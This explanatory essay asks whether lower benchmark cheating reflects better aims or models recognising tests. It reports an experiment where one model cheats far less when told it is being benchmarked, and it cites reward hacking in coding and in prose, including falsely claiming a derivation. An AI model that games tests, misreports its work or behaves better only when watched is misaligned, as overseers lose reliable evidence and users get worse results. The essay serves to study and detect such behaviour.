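A model may cheat less on a benchmark because it has become better at pursuing what the user wants, or because it has learned to recognise tests for cheating and behave well in them. Both produce the same low cheating rate. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents developers from training on them, but a model can still recognise a test it has never seen.

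Changing only whether a task looks like a test can separate the two explanations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 11 November 2026) reported a small experiment of this kind. It used one task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an added line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
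|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model's rate is 46 percentage points lower than the older one's with the line, and 23 points lower without it. On this task, then, about half of the improvement seen in an openly labelled test disappears when the label is removed. The model may also have suspected a test without being told, in which case its rate in ordinary use could be higher than 34%.

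peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the added line has another possible explanation. Mentioning a benchmark of behaviour also hints that shortcuts are unwelcome, so a well-meaning model that was unsure of the rules might change its behaviour too. A better experiment would state in every version that the user doesn't want shortcuts, then vary only the signs of a test. If the model has a better aim, its rate should be low in both versions. If it mainly fits the test, it should cheat more when the task looks like ordinary work. Højmark and colleagues' measure provides another comparison, since a model with a better aim should follow the user even when it believes that the grader rewards the shortcut.

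Developers already have reasons to run such comparisons. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs that test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness improved or worsened behaviour. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also acknowledged that its audits before release failed to warn it of severe misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

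### From coding to prose

The training experiments in this section all used coding tasks, and the cheating rates come from agents working on programming, cybersecurity or similar tasks. These tasks often show the model how it will be scored, and it is usually clear when a response breaks the rules. A model that ends a program before the tests run has done something its training text describes as cheating.

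Padding a medical answer to satisfy a rubric is different, because many honest writers produce long answers, so rewarding length need not strengthen any tendency towards deceit. By the reasoning in the two-character example, flawed scores for prose should cause tics and bad habits more often than broad misconduct. But some gaming in prose is closer to deception. For example, the reward for one rubric-trained policy favoured output that falsely stated it included a derivation. Neither Jose and Stastny nor Højmark and colleagues measured whether rewarding such statements makes a model less honest elsewhere.

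A developer can test this by saving copies of its model from before and after the false claims became common, then giving both copies unrelated tasks that encourage them to misreport their work. To check for reward-seeking, the developer can ask the trained model the same questions in two forms, one that looks like an ordinary user's message and one that looks like a benchmark item. If the benchmark version gets more accurate or more complete answers, the model's benchmark scores overstate the quality users receive.
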